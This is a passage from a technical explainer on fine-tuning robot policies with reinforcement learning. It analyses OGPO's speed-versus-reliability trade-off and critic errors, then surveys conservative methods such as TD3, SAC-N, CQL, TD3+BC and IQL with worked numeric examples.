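| Square | A precise insertion | 400 | 0.99 |
| Tool Hang | Several precise steps, ending with a tool on a rack | 1,000 | 0.999 |
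| Transport | Move an object using two arms | 800 | 0.999 |

The cloned policies generally succeeded in no more than half of their attempts, and online training used no demonstrations. Under basic OGPO, the average length of successful episodes fell sharply at first. The success rate then oscillated on Tool Hang and levelled off on Transport. Patil and colleagues think that the policy tried to finish too quickly and that the resulting failures also made later training less stable.

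The average length covers only successful episodes, so it can fall even if the robot doesn't get faster. Suppose half of the starting positions are easy and take 200 steps, while the others are hard and take 400. If the policy always succeeds, the average is 300. If it then fails in half of the hard cases, the average drops to 267 because there are fewer slow successes. This effect may explain part of the measured gain in speed, although the study's other experiments show policies learning faster movements.

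### How much success the reward trades for speed

If the robot succeeds after $T$ penalised steps, its discounted return is $-(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$. If it never succeeds and the penalties continue forever, the return is $-1/(1-\gamma)$. With a success probability of $p$, the expected return is therefore

$$J = \frac{-1 + p\;\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^T \mid \text{success}\right]}{1-\gamma}$$

Maximising this return means maximising $p\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T \mid \text{success}]$, the success rate multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every step. A reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise would rank policies the same way, so the preference for speed comes from the discount factor and would remain without the penalty of −1 per step.

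Suppose one policy succeeds in 95% of attempts and takes 200 steps, while another succeeds in 80% and takes 100. Their values of $p\gamma^T$ are:

| Discount factor | 95% success in 200 steps | 80% success in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.127 | 0.293 |
| 0.999 | 0.778 | 0.724 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, finishing 100 steps sooner multiplies the value of a success by 2.73, so the faster policy would score higher even if it succeeded in 35% of attempts. With a discount factor of 0.999, the same saving multiplies the value by 1.105, and the faster policy would need to succeed in 86% of attempts to match the slower one.

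On Square, with a discount factor of 0.99, even a perfect critic would therefore strongly favour speed. The stalls and oscillations occurred on Tool Hang and Transport, where saving 100 steps justifies losing only about a tenth of the successes, so the reward is a weaker explanation there.

However, this calculation assumes that a failed attempt continues to incur penalties after the time limit. If training treats the time limit as the end of the task, the penalties stop there. Failing on Transport then costs the same as succeeding after 800 steps, and the quantity to maximise becomes

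$$p\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^T \mid \text{success}\right] + (1-p)\,\gamma^{800}$$

At 0.999, the reliable policy scores 0.800 and the faster one 0.814, so the order reverses. With Tool Hang's limit of 1,000 steps, the scores are almost equal, at 0.796 and 0.797. The published pseudocode ignores future value once a state is terminal, but it doesn't specify whether running out of time counts as terminal. That could determine whether the reward favours the faster policy.

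### Separating the reward from critic error

Patil and colleagues present the trade-off as an example of over-exploiting a badly learned critic, but they also attribute it to the penalty on each step and, in an appendix, to the discount factor. They add that the policy may choose fast actions that ignore gravity or the limits of the robot's joints. The discount factor can't fully explain such actions, because actions the robot can't carry out properly will usually fail or waste time, and an accurate critic would score them low.

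An experiment on a simpler task shows that the reward alone can make a policy move faster. In PushT, the policy controls a dot that pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. With a penalty of −1 per step, OGPO learned to make large movements and finished in fewer steps, while still achieving full success. When the researchers added a penalty on the size of each movement, the policy made smaller movements and stayed closer to the demonstrated paths.

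Patil and colleagues also measured critic error directly, by running checkpoints from early, middle and late training for 32 episodes and comparing the critics' estimates with the actual returns. Under basic OGPO, the estimates varied widely and were sometimes positive, although the true values in these tasks are never positive. The comparison doesn't show that these errors lowered the success rate.

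Calculating $p\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T \mid \text{success}]$ for each checkpoint on Tool Hang and Transport would have tested the reward explanation. If this value rises while success falls, the reward favours the change. If it falls too, training has made the policy worse by its own objective, and the reward doesn't explain the lost success. For example, if success drops from 90% to 60% at a discount factor of 0.999, successful episodes must become more than 405 steps shorter for the value to rise. If the reward is −1 per step and time-outs end the task after 1,000 steps, shortening successful episodes from 500 to about 320 steps would be enough.

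The charts show success and episode length, but the study doesn't combine them in this way. Critic errors or unstable updates are a more likely explanation for the oscillation on Tool Hang than a preference built into the reward, since a fixed reward would not favour high success, then low, then high again. The plateau on Transport is more ambiguous, because a policy could settle at a lower success rate if the reward favoured speed.

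### Critics that use images

An experiment with camera images on Square gives clearer evidence of critic error. The simulator can provide either images or the state, which is the exact positions of the robot and objects. Patil and colleagues varied the input to the policy and the critic separately. A frozen vision-language model from the pretrained robot policy π0.5 first converted the images into numerical features.

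| Policy's input | Critic's input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State | State | Trained effectively |
| Images | State | Trained effectively |
| Images | Images | Failed |
| State | Images | Collapsed |

The reward was the same in all four cases, so it can't explain the difference. The policy could also learn from images when its critic used the state. The image-based critic must therefore have caused the failures.

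Patil and colleagues suggest that critics learn less accurately from images and so become easier to exploit. But a critic that ranked actions almost at random could also ruin a policy, without the policy exploiting any particular error. If the estimated values rose while success fell, that would point to exploitation, but the study doesn't report how the estimates changed in these runs.

A real robot usually has no exact record of where every object is, so its critic can rarely use the state. The researchers therefore tried to make the image-based critic more reliable by averaging its training targets over several possible next actions, which reduces the noise from sampling a single one. This helped modestly, but averaging can't remove an error that affects most of the sampled actions.

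A stronger remedy, called OGPO+χ², adds a penalty for moving away from a copy of the policy that updates much more slowly than the usual reference. It subtracts $\beta\omega_{\text{slow}}$ from each advantage, where $\omega_{\text{slow}}$ is the same probability ratio as before, but relative to the slow copy. Averaged over the trained policy's own actions, this ratio equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\omega_{\text{slow}}\right] = 1 + \chi^2(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{slow}})$$

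Like the KL divergence, the $\chi^2$ divergence measures how much two policies differ, but it penalises large increases in the probability of rare actions much more heavily. If an action has a probability of 1% under the slow copy, raising it to 10% gives a KL divergence of 0.14 and a $\chi^2$ divergence of 0.82. Raising it to 50% instead increases the KL divergence about 11-fold, to 1.61, and the $\chi^2$ divergence about 30-fold, to 24.3.

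According to Patil and colleagues, PPO's clip was not enough on image-based tasks, and other natural penalties also failed. They cite an appendix section for the derivation and the comparison, but it covers the noise added to the denoising steps, so it is hard to judge how carefully they tuned the alternatives. Their settings for LIBERO, another image-based benchmark, are at least consistent with a need for slower change, since the reference policy moves only 0.1% of the way towards the trained policy at each update, instead of 5%.

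### Cloning successful episodes

For tasks with exact states, the repair that mattered most was simple. OGPO+ stores every successful episode in a separate buffer and adds behaviour cloning on those actions to the policy's loss:

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda L_{\text{BC}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ was 1 on the Robomimic tasks. The cloning term raises the probability of actions from successful episodes but does not directly lower the probability of actions from failed episodes. On Tool Hang and Transport, the term shifted training towards reliable success, and the researchers found it more important than any other change in OGPO+.

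This may partly be because cloning also counteracts haste. Training samples steps from the success buffer, so a successful episode that took 400 steps supplies twice as many examples as one that took 200. The cloning term also adds a preference for success that was not in the reward. It would help whether the earlier problem came from the critic or from the reward, so its benefits don't show which was the cause.

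Patil and colleagues also argue mathematically that cloning protects successful behaviour. They equate the flow-matching loss, apart from a constant, with the KL divergence from the successful actions to the policy, and conclude that the penalty for abandoning a successful action is unlimited. This can't be exactly right, because the KL divergence becomes infinite when the policy stops producing an action that is still in the buffer, while the flow-matching loss is the squared difference between two finite directions and so remains finite. The loss pulls the policy back towards successful actions, but a large enough error in the critic can outweigh it. Soft penalties of this kind also failed to prevent QF3's temporary collapse when it was run without its clip.

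Cloning successes also requires a policy that already succeeds sometimes. The intended starting point is a policy that succeeds in more than 10% of attempts.

### Updating only where the critics agree

OGPO+CA addresses the drop in performance that often follows the switch from cloning to online training. It calculates each action's advantage separately for every critic and sets the advantage to zero unless they all agree on its sign. If they agree, it uses the smallest of the advantages in absolute size. With $A_{j,m}$ as critic $m$'s advantage for action $j$, the conservative advantage is

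$$\hat A_j^{\text{cons}} = \begin{cases} \min_m A_{j,m} & \text{if all are positive}\\ \max_m A_{j,m} & \text{if all are negative}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In this invented example, three critics score four actions:

| Action | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −80 | −58 | −85 |
| B | −95 | −68 | −101 |
| C | −105 | −72 | −80 |
| D | −120 | −82 | −114 |

The critics' average scores are −100, −70 and −95. Subtracting each critic's average gives the advantages:

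| Action | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 3 | Average advantage | Conservative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +20 | +12 | +10 | +14.0 | +10 |
| B | +5 | +2 | −6 | +0.3 | 0 |
| C | −5 | −2 | +15 | +2.7 | 0 |
| D | −20 | −12 | −19 | −17.0 | −12 |

Critic 2's scores average 25 to 30 points higher than the others, but this difference disappears when its own average is subtracted. Critic 3 scores action C much higher relative to the other actions than Critics 1 and 2 do. The average advantage would make C more likely because of this outlier, although two of the three critics rate C below average. The conservative advantage leaves C's probability unchanged.

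With ten critics, the rule rarely allows an update by chance, but it also blocks most useful updates. If an action is exactly average and the critics' errors are independent and symmetric, all ten agree on a sign only 0.2% of the time. If each critic independently gets the sign right 90% of the time, all ten get it right only 35% of the time.

In practice, the critics' errors are correlated, because all ten train on the same buffer with targets that depend on their combined estimates. The rule protects only against disagreement between the critics, which is a partial sign of error, so it lets the update through if they all overrate the same action.

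In the charts, OGPO+CA largely removes the initial drop in success, and its critics' estimates stay closer to the actual returns. This is better evidence of critic error than the benefit from cloning is, because the new rule doesn't change the reward. If a faster but riskier action really earned a higher return, accurate critics would all give it a positive advantage, and the policy would still learn it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the rule also makes updates smaller and less frequent, and a slower version of basic OGPO might avoid some of the same problems. Patil and colleagues advise against slowing training by adjusting its settings, but they don't report a comparison with the same average update size.

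### What the ablations found

In an ablation, researchers change or remove one part of a method to see how much it matters. Patil and colleagues tested these changes, mostly on the Robomimic tasks:

| Change | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Clone the policy's sampled actions, weighted by advantage | Failed across the Robomimic tasks |
| Weight the probabilities of denoising chains by an exponential of the advantage | Better than weighted cloning, but worse than OGPO+CA |
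| The same, using only positive advantages | Better again, but without full success on Tool Hang |
| Estimate probability ratios from the flow-matching loss (OFPO++) | Better than weighted cloning, but collapsed on Transport |
| Ignore negative advantages in OGPO | Little effect on Square and Tool Hang, worse on Transport |
| Pass the critic's gradient through the denoising chain | Often failed catastrophically |
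| Divide advantages by their standard deviation within each group | Worse |
| Add best-of-N selection | Small gains, sometimes with larger oscillations |
| Add Cal-QL and WSRL | Slightly better than basic OGPO, but did not prevent collapse |

The version of AWR in this comparison clones actions sampled from the current policy instead of actions from the buffer, as in the previous section's version. It can therefore move beyond the recorded actions, but it still imitates poorly rated actions to some extent. With $\beta = 1$, an action with an advantage of −1 receives a weight of 0.37.

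Negative advantages seem to matter most when the policy has to unlearn poor behaviour. On Square and Tool Hang, imitating the better actions was nearly enough. On Transport, the policy also had to avoid poor behaviour learned from demonstrations by people of mixed skill, and performance fell without the negative advantages.

Patil and colleagues conclude that PPO works best because it exploits the critic most aggressively. This makes sense in online training, where the robot soon tries an overrated action and the critic's estimate can be corrected. But the same aggressiveness contributed to the failures of basic OGPO. Patil and colleagues also compare the alternatives with OGPO+CA, which includes a protection against critic error, so part of its advantage may come from that protection and not from PPO. They also describe one alternative inconsistently, as weighting the probabilities of denoising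 chains in the main text but as using a weighted flow-matching loss in the appendix.

Dividing by the standard deviation may have produced a poor result because it gives the scores in every state the same spread. Suppose all 32 actions in one state are almost equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, while in another state the choice matters and the standard deviation is 10. After the division, the policy learns as strongly from the tiny differences in the first state, which may be mostly critic error, as from the large and useful ones in the second. The researchers themselves attribute the result to PPO's sensitivity to very large and very small advantages.

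Best-of-N probably adds little because training has already moved the policy towards actions that the critic scores highly. Choosing the best of eight candidates reuses much of the same information, including the critic's errors. The researchers recommend leaving out best-of-N when the extra computation is a concern.

Cal-QL pretrains a cautious critic on existing data, and WSRL starts online training with data from the pretrained policy. In the robot fine-tuning experiments, critics learned most efficiently when they started from random weights, without any offline reinforcement learning. Protecting the first online updates was apparently not enough to keep later training stable on these tasks.

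The paper also examines which actions OGPO changed, using 64 actions sampled from the policies trained by each method in two states from a Tool Hang demonstration. When the critic's gradient pointed in a similar direction for most actions, OGPO moved its actions in that direction. The actions still varied, but mainly in directions that hardly affected the critic's score. This could preserve several good ways of doing a task, but an error in the critic could also eliminate useful variety. The analysis gives only a rough picture because it projects the actions into two dimensions with UMAP, which can distort distances.

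### Limits of the study and later work

All of these experiments were in simulation. The paper presents most results as learning curves and gives few numerical success rates, so the size of many improvements is hard to judge. Several findings about alternative remedies are explicitly anecdotal. These include the claims that averaging the critic's targets did not improve the trade-off between success and speed, and that neither cautious critics nor more updates per step were enough to prevent the initial drop.

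Patil and colleagues' advice about pessimism is also inconsistent with their results. They conclude by advising against pessimistic updates to the policy or critic, but their appendix reports that the best target on almost all tasks was the lower estimate from two randomly chosen critics, a common form of pessimism. The settings tables list the mean of all critics for Robomimic, the kitchen tasks and LIBERO, and the minimum of all critics for a set of tasks with a robotic hand. The conservative advantage is itself cautious, since it uses the smallest advantage on which the critics agree. The experiments don't support avoiding pessimism altogether, though they may support choosing its form carefully.

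The released code also differs from the version used for the published results. The researchers recommend noise that shrinks towards the end of denoising, which they found more stable, but the runs in the paper used constant noise. A replication with the recommended settings might therefore produce different learning curves.

The test conditions favoured OGPO over methods that make small corrections, because every method started from a weak cloned policy and had no demonstrations during online training. Under these conditions, OGPO did well on precise and long tasks. It was less effective on the robotic-hand tasks, where EXPO performed strongly. EXPO also did well on other tasks when it had offline data. DSRL sometimes crashed despite heavy tuning, which the researchers attribute partly to their use of a flow policy instead of a diffusion policy.

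Computation may be a larger obstacle for big robot models. With 256 states per batch and 32 actions per state, each policy update generates 8,192 actions. Each action takes ten denoising steps, so an update requires 81,920 evaluations of the policy network. This was feasible in the main experiments because the policies had only four hidden layers of 512 units. Patil and colleagues identify the computation needed for models with billions of parameters as the method's main limitation.

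Several later papers use or adapt OGPO. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) uses it as a representative method for training a policy against a critic, and compares it with best-of-N and advantage-weighted regression. *VaDar* (2026) keeps OGPO's policy update but replaces the critic's single score with a combination of scores for several subgoals. Neither paper is confirmed to have independently replicated the trade-off between success and speed or the failures with image-based critics.

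*OVOGO* (2026) adapts the approach to offline training of large robot policies that take images and language as input. It points out that OGPO was designed for fairly small policies whose replay buffer keeps receiving new data. Offline training has no new data to correct the critic, so it needs another way to keep the critic reliable as the policy's actions change.

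## Conservative critics and constraints to the data

Several training methods limit the damage from critic errors. Pessimistic methods lower the estimated value of actions with little or no data. Others keep the policy close to the recorded actions, or keep unrecorded actions out of the critic's targets. Most of these methods date from 2018 to 2021, and researchers have since found drawbacks in each.

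### The minimum of two critics

Double Q-learning trains two critics and uses each to value the actions that the other one favours. In the version for continuous actions, one policy $\pi_1$ maximises $Q_1$, another policy $\pi_2$ maximises $Q_2$, and the training targets are

$$y_1 = r + \gamma\, Q_2(s', \pi_1(s')), \qquad y_2 = r + \gamma\, Q_1(s', \pi_2(s'))$$

If the two critics' errors were independent, $Q_2$ would give an unbiased estimate for an action that $Q_1$ overestimates. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, tested this on simulated walking robots and found that the critics still overestimated. Both critics learn from the same replay buffer and from each other's estimates, so their errors are correlated. A variant that pairs one critic with its own target network took less computation but hardly helped, because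 the two networks were too similar.

Their algorithm, TD3, therefore uses the lower of the two estimates in the target for both critics:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_i\big(s', \pi(s') + \epsilon\big)$$

The small random noise $\epsilon$ reduces the effect of narrow peaks in the critic's estimates. TD3 also updates the policy once for every two critic updates, so that the critic's error can shrink first.

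TD3 uses the minimum of two critics' estimates to limit the overestimates that bootstrapping would pass to earlier states. This does less to stop the policy from choosing an overrated action, because the policy follows the gradient of the first critic alone.

Taking the minimum of the two critics also biases the estimate downward. If two estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lower one is too low by $0.56\sigma$ on average. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, repeated backups would turn this into an underestimate of about 5.6 if nothing else raised the values. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger consider this far less harmful than overestimation, because the policy avoids underrated actions and their values therefore don't spread. That is reasonable unless the underrated action is the best one. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement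 Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) describes a milder version that mixes the minimum with the average of the two critics.

The 2018 results show how much the choice of target mattered in online training. The scores are average returns over ten runs of a million steps, and all four versions share TD3's other changes:

| Value used in the target | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
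|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of two critics | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| One critic | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Double Q-learning | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Critic and its target network | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

Taking the minimum raised the return almost fivefold on Ant but made no clear difference on HalfCheetah, so overestimation was probably not what limited performance there.

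### Larger ensembles

Adding critics can reduce noise or increase pessimism, depending on how the target combines their estimates. REDQ, an online algorithm introduced in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (2021), trains ten critics and takes the minimum of two chosen at random for each target. *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that REDQ needs this protection because of its high update-to-data ratio. The REDQ paper reports that the algorithm's average bias stayed slightly below zero for most of training, and that the bias varied much less than with a plain average of the critics.

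SAC-N, an offline method, takes the minimum over all $N$ critics. An invented state with three actions shows how this works. The dataset contains actions A and B equally often and never contains C, which is worthless but overrated:

| Action | True value | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 3 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| B | 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
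| C | 0 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.8 |

A policy chooses C if it maximises the average and A if it maximises the minimum. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no immediate reward, using the minimum also lowers the target for the previous state from 2.97 to 1.88, close to the correct value of 1.98.

Taking the minimum works here only because the critics disagree enough about C. If their estimates for C were 3.4, 3.0 and 2.6, the average would still be 3.0, but the minimum would be 2.6 and the policy would choose C. Like OGPO+CA's conservative advantage, the minimum can't remove an error that all the critics share.

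More critics make the minimum more pessimistic, but with rapidly diminishing returns. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *ACTIVE*, give an approximation for normally distributed estimates with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{i \le N} Q_i\Big] \approx \mu - c_N\,\sigma, \qquad c_N = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N - \pi/8}{N - \pi/4 + 1}\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and $\pi$ is about 3.14. The multiplier $c_N$ is about 0.60 for 2 critics, 1.56 for 10, 2.25 for 50 and 3.03 for 500. In the example where the critics nearly agree, the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1 for A and 0.4 for C. The expected minimum for A exceeds that for C only when $0.3\,c_N$ is greater than 1, which takes about 1,400 critics. If the standard deviation for C were 0.8, eight critics would be enough.

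This explains why SAC-N can need so many critics, and why making them disagree takes less compute than adding more. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021), SAC-N needed 200 to 500 critics on the Hopper tasks. EDAC, which adds a loss term to make the critics more diverse, needed fewer than 50 and scored slightly higher. On datasets taken from another agent's replay buffer, SAC-N worked well with five or fewer, probably because such data contain a wider range of actions. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes SAC-N as often needing a large ensemble for stable performance.

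### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) doesn't rely on disagreement between critics. It changes the critic's loss so that training lowers high estimates in general and raises the estimates of recorded actions. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use this loss in their main version:

$$L = \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, L_{\text{TD}}$$

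The last term is the ordinary temporal-difference loss. The logarithm of the sum is close to the highest estimate in the state, so minimising it mainly lowers that estimate. The second term in the brackets pushes the estimates for recorded actions back up. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In a table with one entry per action, the gradient for each entry is

$$\alpha\big(p(a) - d(a)\big) + d(a)\big(Q(a) - y(a)\big)$$

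where $p(a)$ is the action's share of the sum of exponentials, $d(a)$ is its share of the data and $y(a)$ is its target. Suppose a single critic starts with estimates of 2, 1 and 3 for the same three actions, and the targets for A and B are correct. C accounts for 67% of the sum of exponentials and none of the data, so the penalty lowers C most. With $\alpha = 1$ and a learning rate of 1, the estimates change as follows:

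| Action | True value | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2.00 | 2.26 | 2.23 | 2.16 |
| B | 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.53 | 1.54 |
| C | 0 | 3.00 | 2.33 | 1.90 | 1.58 |

A ranks first after two steps. With more training, C's estimate keeps falling because the dataset has no outcome for C to provide a target. A and B settle at about 1.75 and 1.25, which is only half the true gap between them. The penalty pulls their estimates together because the two actions appear equally often in the dataset.

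### What the lower bound guarantees

Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL can give a lower bound on a policy's value. Their theorem covers a version of the loss that lowers the critic's values for the current policy's actions, instead of using the log-sum-exp term. If $\alpha$ is large enough to outweigh sampling error, then with high probability the critic's average estimate over the policy's actions is no higher than the policy's true value at every state in the dataset.

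The guarantee is about this average and not about each action. For a single decision without sampling error, the theorem's version of the loss gives

$$\hat Q(a) = Q(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{d(a)} - 1\right)$$

If the policy always chooses A and $\alpha = 0.2$, the estimates are 1.8 for A and 1.2 for B. The bound holds because 1.8 is below the policy's true value of 2, although the critic overestimates B. With $\alpha = 1$, the estimates are 1.0 for A and 2.0 for B. The bound still holds, but the critic now ranks the worse action first. A lower bound on the policy's value therefore doesn't guarantee a good ranking of actions, which policy extraction depends on.

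The formula also divides by $d(a)$, which is zero for C. Kumar and colleagues assume for simplicity that the dataset contains every action at least once in each state it covers, so the exact result doesn't apply to an action with no data. The penalty would lower such an action's estimated value, as in the three-action example, but if the critic is a neural network, the estimate also depends on how it generalises from other actions. They extend the bound to linear critics and to some neural networks under special assumptions, and leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work. The bound applies only to states in the dataset, and the policy may reach others when it acts.

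A version without the term that raises recorded actions gives a lower bound for each action separately, but it is much more pessimistic. Kumar and colleagues compared predicted and actual returns on three Hopper datasets. Positive numbers are overestimates:

| Dataset | CQL | CQL without the raising term | Minimum of 2 critics | Minimum of 20 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43 | −151 | 3.7 million | 24,050 |
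| Mixed | −11 | −23 | 15 million | 2,470 |
| Medium | −7.5 | −157 | 26 trillion | 885,000 |

Taking the minimum of two critics had worked well online but failed here. Even 20 critics were far too few, which is consistent with SAC-N later needing hundreds on the same robot. CQL also scored well by the standards of 2020, especially on datasets that combined several policies. On a mix of random and expert data for Hopper, it scored 110.5, against 10.1 for behaviour cloning and 11.1 for the best earlier offline method in the comparison.

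In each state, CQL's underestimate averages $\alpha$ times the $\chi^2$ divergence between the policy and the data, the same measure that OGPO+χ² penalises. If the policy always chooses one action, this divergence is 1 when the action makes up half of the data and 9 when it makes up a tenth. CQL is therefore most pessimistic about a good action when most of the data are bad. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that CQL scored lower on Walker2d and HalfCheetah as the share of random data mixed with expert data increased.

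A more selective penalty lowers only estimates that could change the policy's behaviour. Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues, in *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning*, sample several actions $\hat a$ from the current policy, take the one the critic rates highest and compare it with the recorded action $a$:

$$\Delta(s,a) = \Big(\max\big\{0,\; \max_{\hat a \sim \pi} Q(s,\hat a) - Q(s,a)\big\}\Big)^2$$

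An overrated action is not penalized if its estimate is still below that of the recorded action. In the three-action state, C's estimate of 3 incurs a penalty of 1 where the recorded action is A and 4 where it is B. But if C had a low estimate and the policy sampled A, the penalty would still be 1 wherever the recorded action is B, although A really is better. The formula therefore penalizes real improvements on poor recorded actions as well as overestimates. Fakoor and colleagues combine this penalty with a cloning term on the policy, because limiting the estimates alone doesn't keep the policy in the region where they are reliable.

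### Cloning terms

TD3+BC leaves the critic's loss as it is in TD3 and restrains the policy instead. It has the same form as DDPG+BC, with TD3's minimum in the critic's targets:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\,Q\big(s,\mu_\theta(s)\big) - \lambda \lVert \mu_\theta(s) - a \rVert^2\,\Big]$$

The behavior-cloning term is meant to reduce extrapolation error. It also limits how far these errors spread, because the policy supplies the next actions in the critic's targets.

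This restraint limits performance if the recorded actions are poor. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the policy cannot settle on the best action if the recorded action is different, however small the cloning weight. This is because the critic's gradient is zero at the best action, but the cloning term still pulls towards the recorded action, so training moves the policy away from the optimum.

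They illustrated this with a single decision in which an action is a point in the plane. The value of an action is minus its squared distance from the origin, so the best action is $(0,0)$, and 10,000 recorded actions scatter around $(2,2)$. They tested three kinds of cloning term, and all three policies stopped between the two points. With the squared distance and an exact critic, each coordinate of the policy's action is

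$$\frac{2\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the policy chooses $(1,1)$, which has a value of −2, compared with an average of −10 for the recorded actions. At $\lambda = 0.1$, it chooses about $(0.18, 0.18)$, with a value of −0.07. With cloning, the policy here improves greatly on the recorded actions but does not reach the best result.

When the cloning term uses squared distance, the limit depends on the average recorded action in a state. If the individual actions were poor but their average was the best action, the cloning term would not pull the policy away from it. The example also assumes an accurate critic. If the critic were inaccurate, reducing the cloning weight could move the policy to a much worse action.

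### Implicit Q-learning

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains its critic without ever asking for the value of an unrecorded action. It adds a second network $V(s)$ and fits it to the critic's estimates for recorded actions with an uneven squared loss:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2\,\Big], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Actions rated above $V(s)$ receive the weight $\tau$, and actions rated below it receive $1-\tau$. At $\tau = 0.5$, $V(s)$ is the average value of the recorded actions. As $\tau$ approaches 1, it approaches the value of the best recorded action. The critic then trains on

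$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

and a separate policy usually learns by advantage-weighted regression.

In the three-action state, the recorded actions A and B are equally common and have values of 2 and 1, which gives $V = 1 + \tau$. With $\tau = 0.9$, $V$ is 1.9, close to the value of A. The estimate for C has no effect, however high it is, because C is not in the data. If A made up only a tenth of the data, $\tau = 0.9$ would give 1.5 and $\tau = 0.99$ would give 1.92. Data with few good actions therefore require a higher $\tau$ to bring $V$ close to the value of the best recorded action.

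Avoiding unrecorded actions removes one source of error, but a high $\tau$ still allows maximisation bias among the recorded ones, because $V(s)$ then follows whichever has the highest estimate, including one that is high by mistake. Chen and colleagues argue that $V(s)$ can overfit the critic's initial errors, which bootstrapping then passes to other states. They trained SQL, a close relative of IQL, on a maze dataset with a setting equivalent to a high $\tau$. The critic's values diverged without two stabilising techniques, layer normalisation and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). Adding these made divergence less common but did not rule it out. Their remedy is to train several $V$ networks and use the lowest value in the critic's targets.

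### The theoretical case for pessimism

The argument for pessimism needs only a few lines for a single decision. Suppose $\hat Q(a)$ is the estimate for action $a$, and the true value is known to lie within $\Gamma(a)$ of it. A pessimistic policy chooses the action $\hat a$ with the highest lower limit, $\hat Q(a) - \Gamma(a)$. For any other action $a$,

$$Q(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat Q(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat Q(a) - \Gamma(a) \;\ge\; Q(a) - 2\,\Gamma(a)$$

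The chosen action is therefore at most $2\Gamma(a)$ worse than $a$. If $a$ is the best action, this bound depends only on how precisely the data determine the value of $a$, so uncertainty about worse actions doesn't affect the bound.

A policy that maximises $\hat Q$ has a weaker guarantee, because its loss can be as large as $\Gamma(a) + \Gamma(\hat a)$. The second term may be very large, since maximisation tends to pick actions with large errors. In the three-action state, suppose the estimates are $2 \pm 0.1$ for A and $3 \pm 3$ for C. Maximising the estimate selects C, while maximising the lower limit selects A, whose lower limit is 1.9, compared with 0 for C.

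*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) develops the theoretical case for tasks with many steps. Its guarantee depends on how well the data cover the states and actions that a good policy would visit. The dataset has to contain good behaviour, but it doesn't have to contain every possible action, which would be impractical for a robot arm. If the margin of error is $2/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ recordings and the loss is at most twice that margin, 100 recordings of the best action limit the loss to 0.4, while four limit it only to 2. Without any recordings of good behaviour, pessimism can keep the policy from doing much worse than the data but can't make it good.

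The argument requires margins $\Gamma(a)$ that contain the true values, and deep networks don't provide them. Ensemble disagreement is only a rough substitute, as the example with three agreeing critics shows. Pessimism also differs from maximising the posterior mean, which is the average result over everything the data leave possible. Given a choice between $2 \pm 0.1$ and $2.5 \pm 1$, a pessimistic policy takes the first, even if the second is better on average. This is sensible when failures do serious harm, but otherwise it gives up some performance.

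### Separating value learning from action

Training the critic can require a stricter constraint than is best for acting. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Mildly Constrained Evaluation Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in methods like TD3+BC, the same policy supplies the next actions in the critic's targets and controls the robot. They found that the best constraint for acting was milder than the one that kept the values stable, and could lie outside the stable range.

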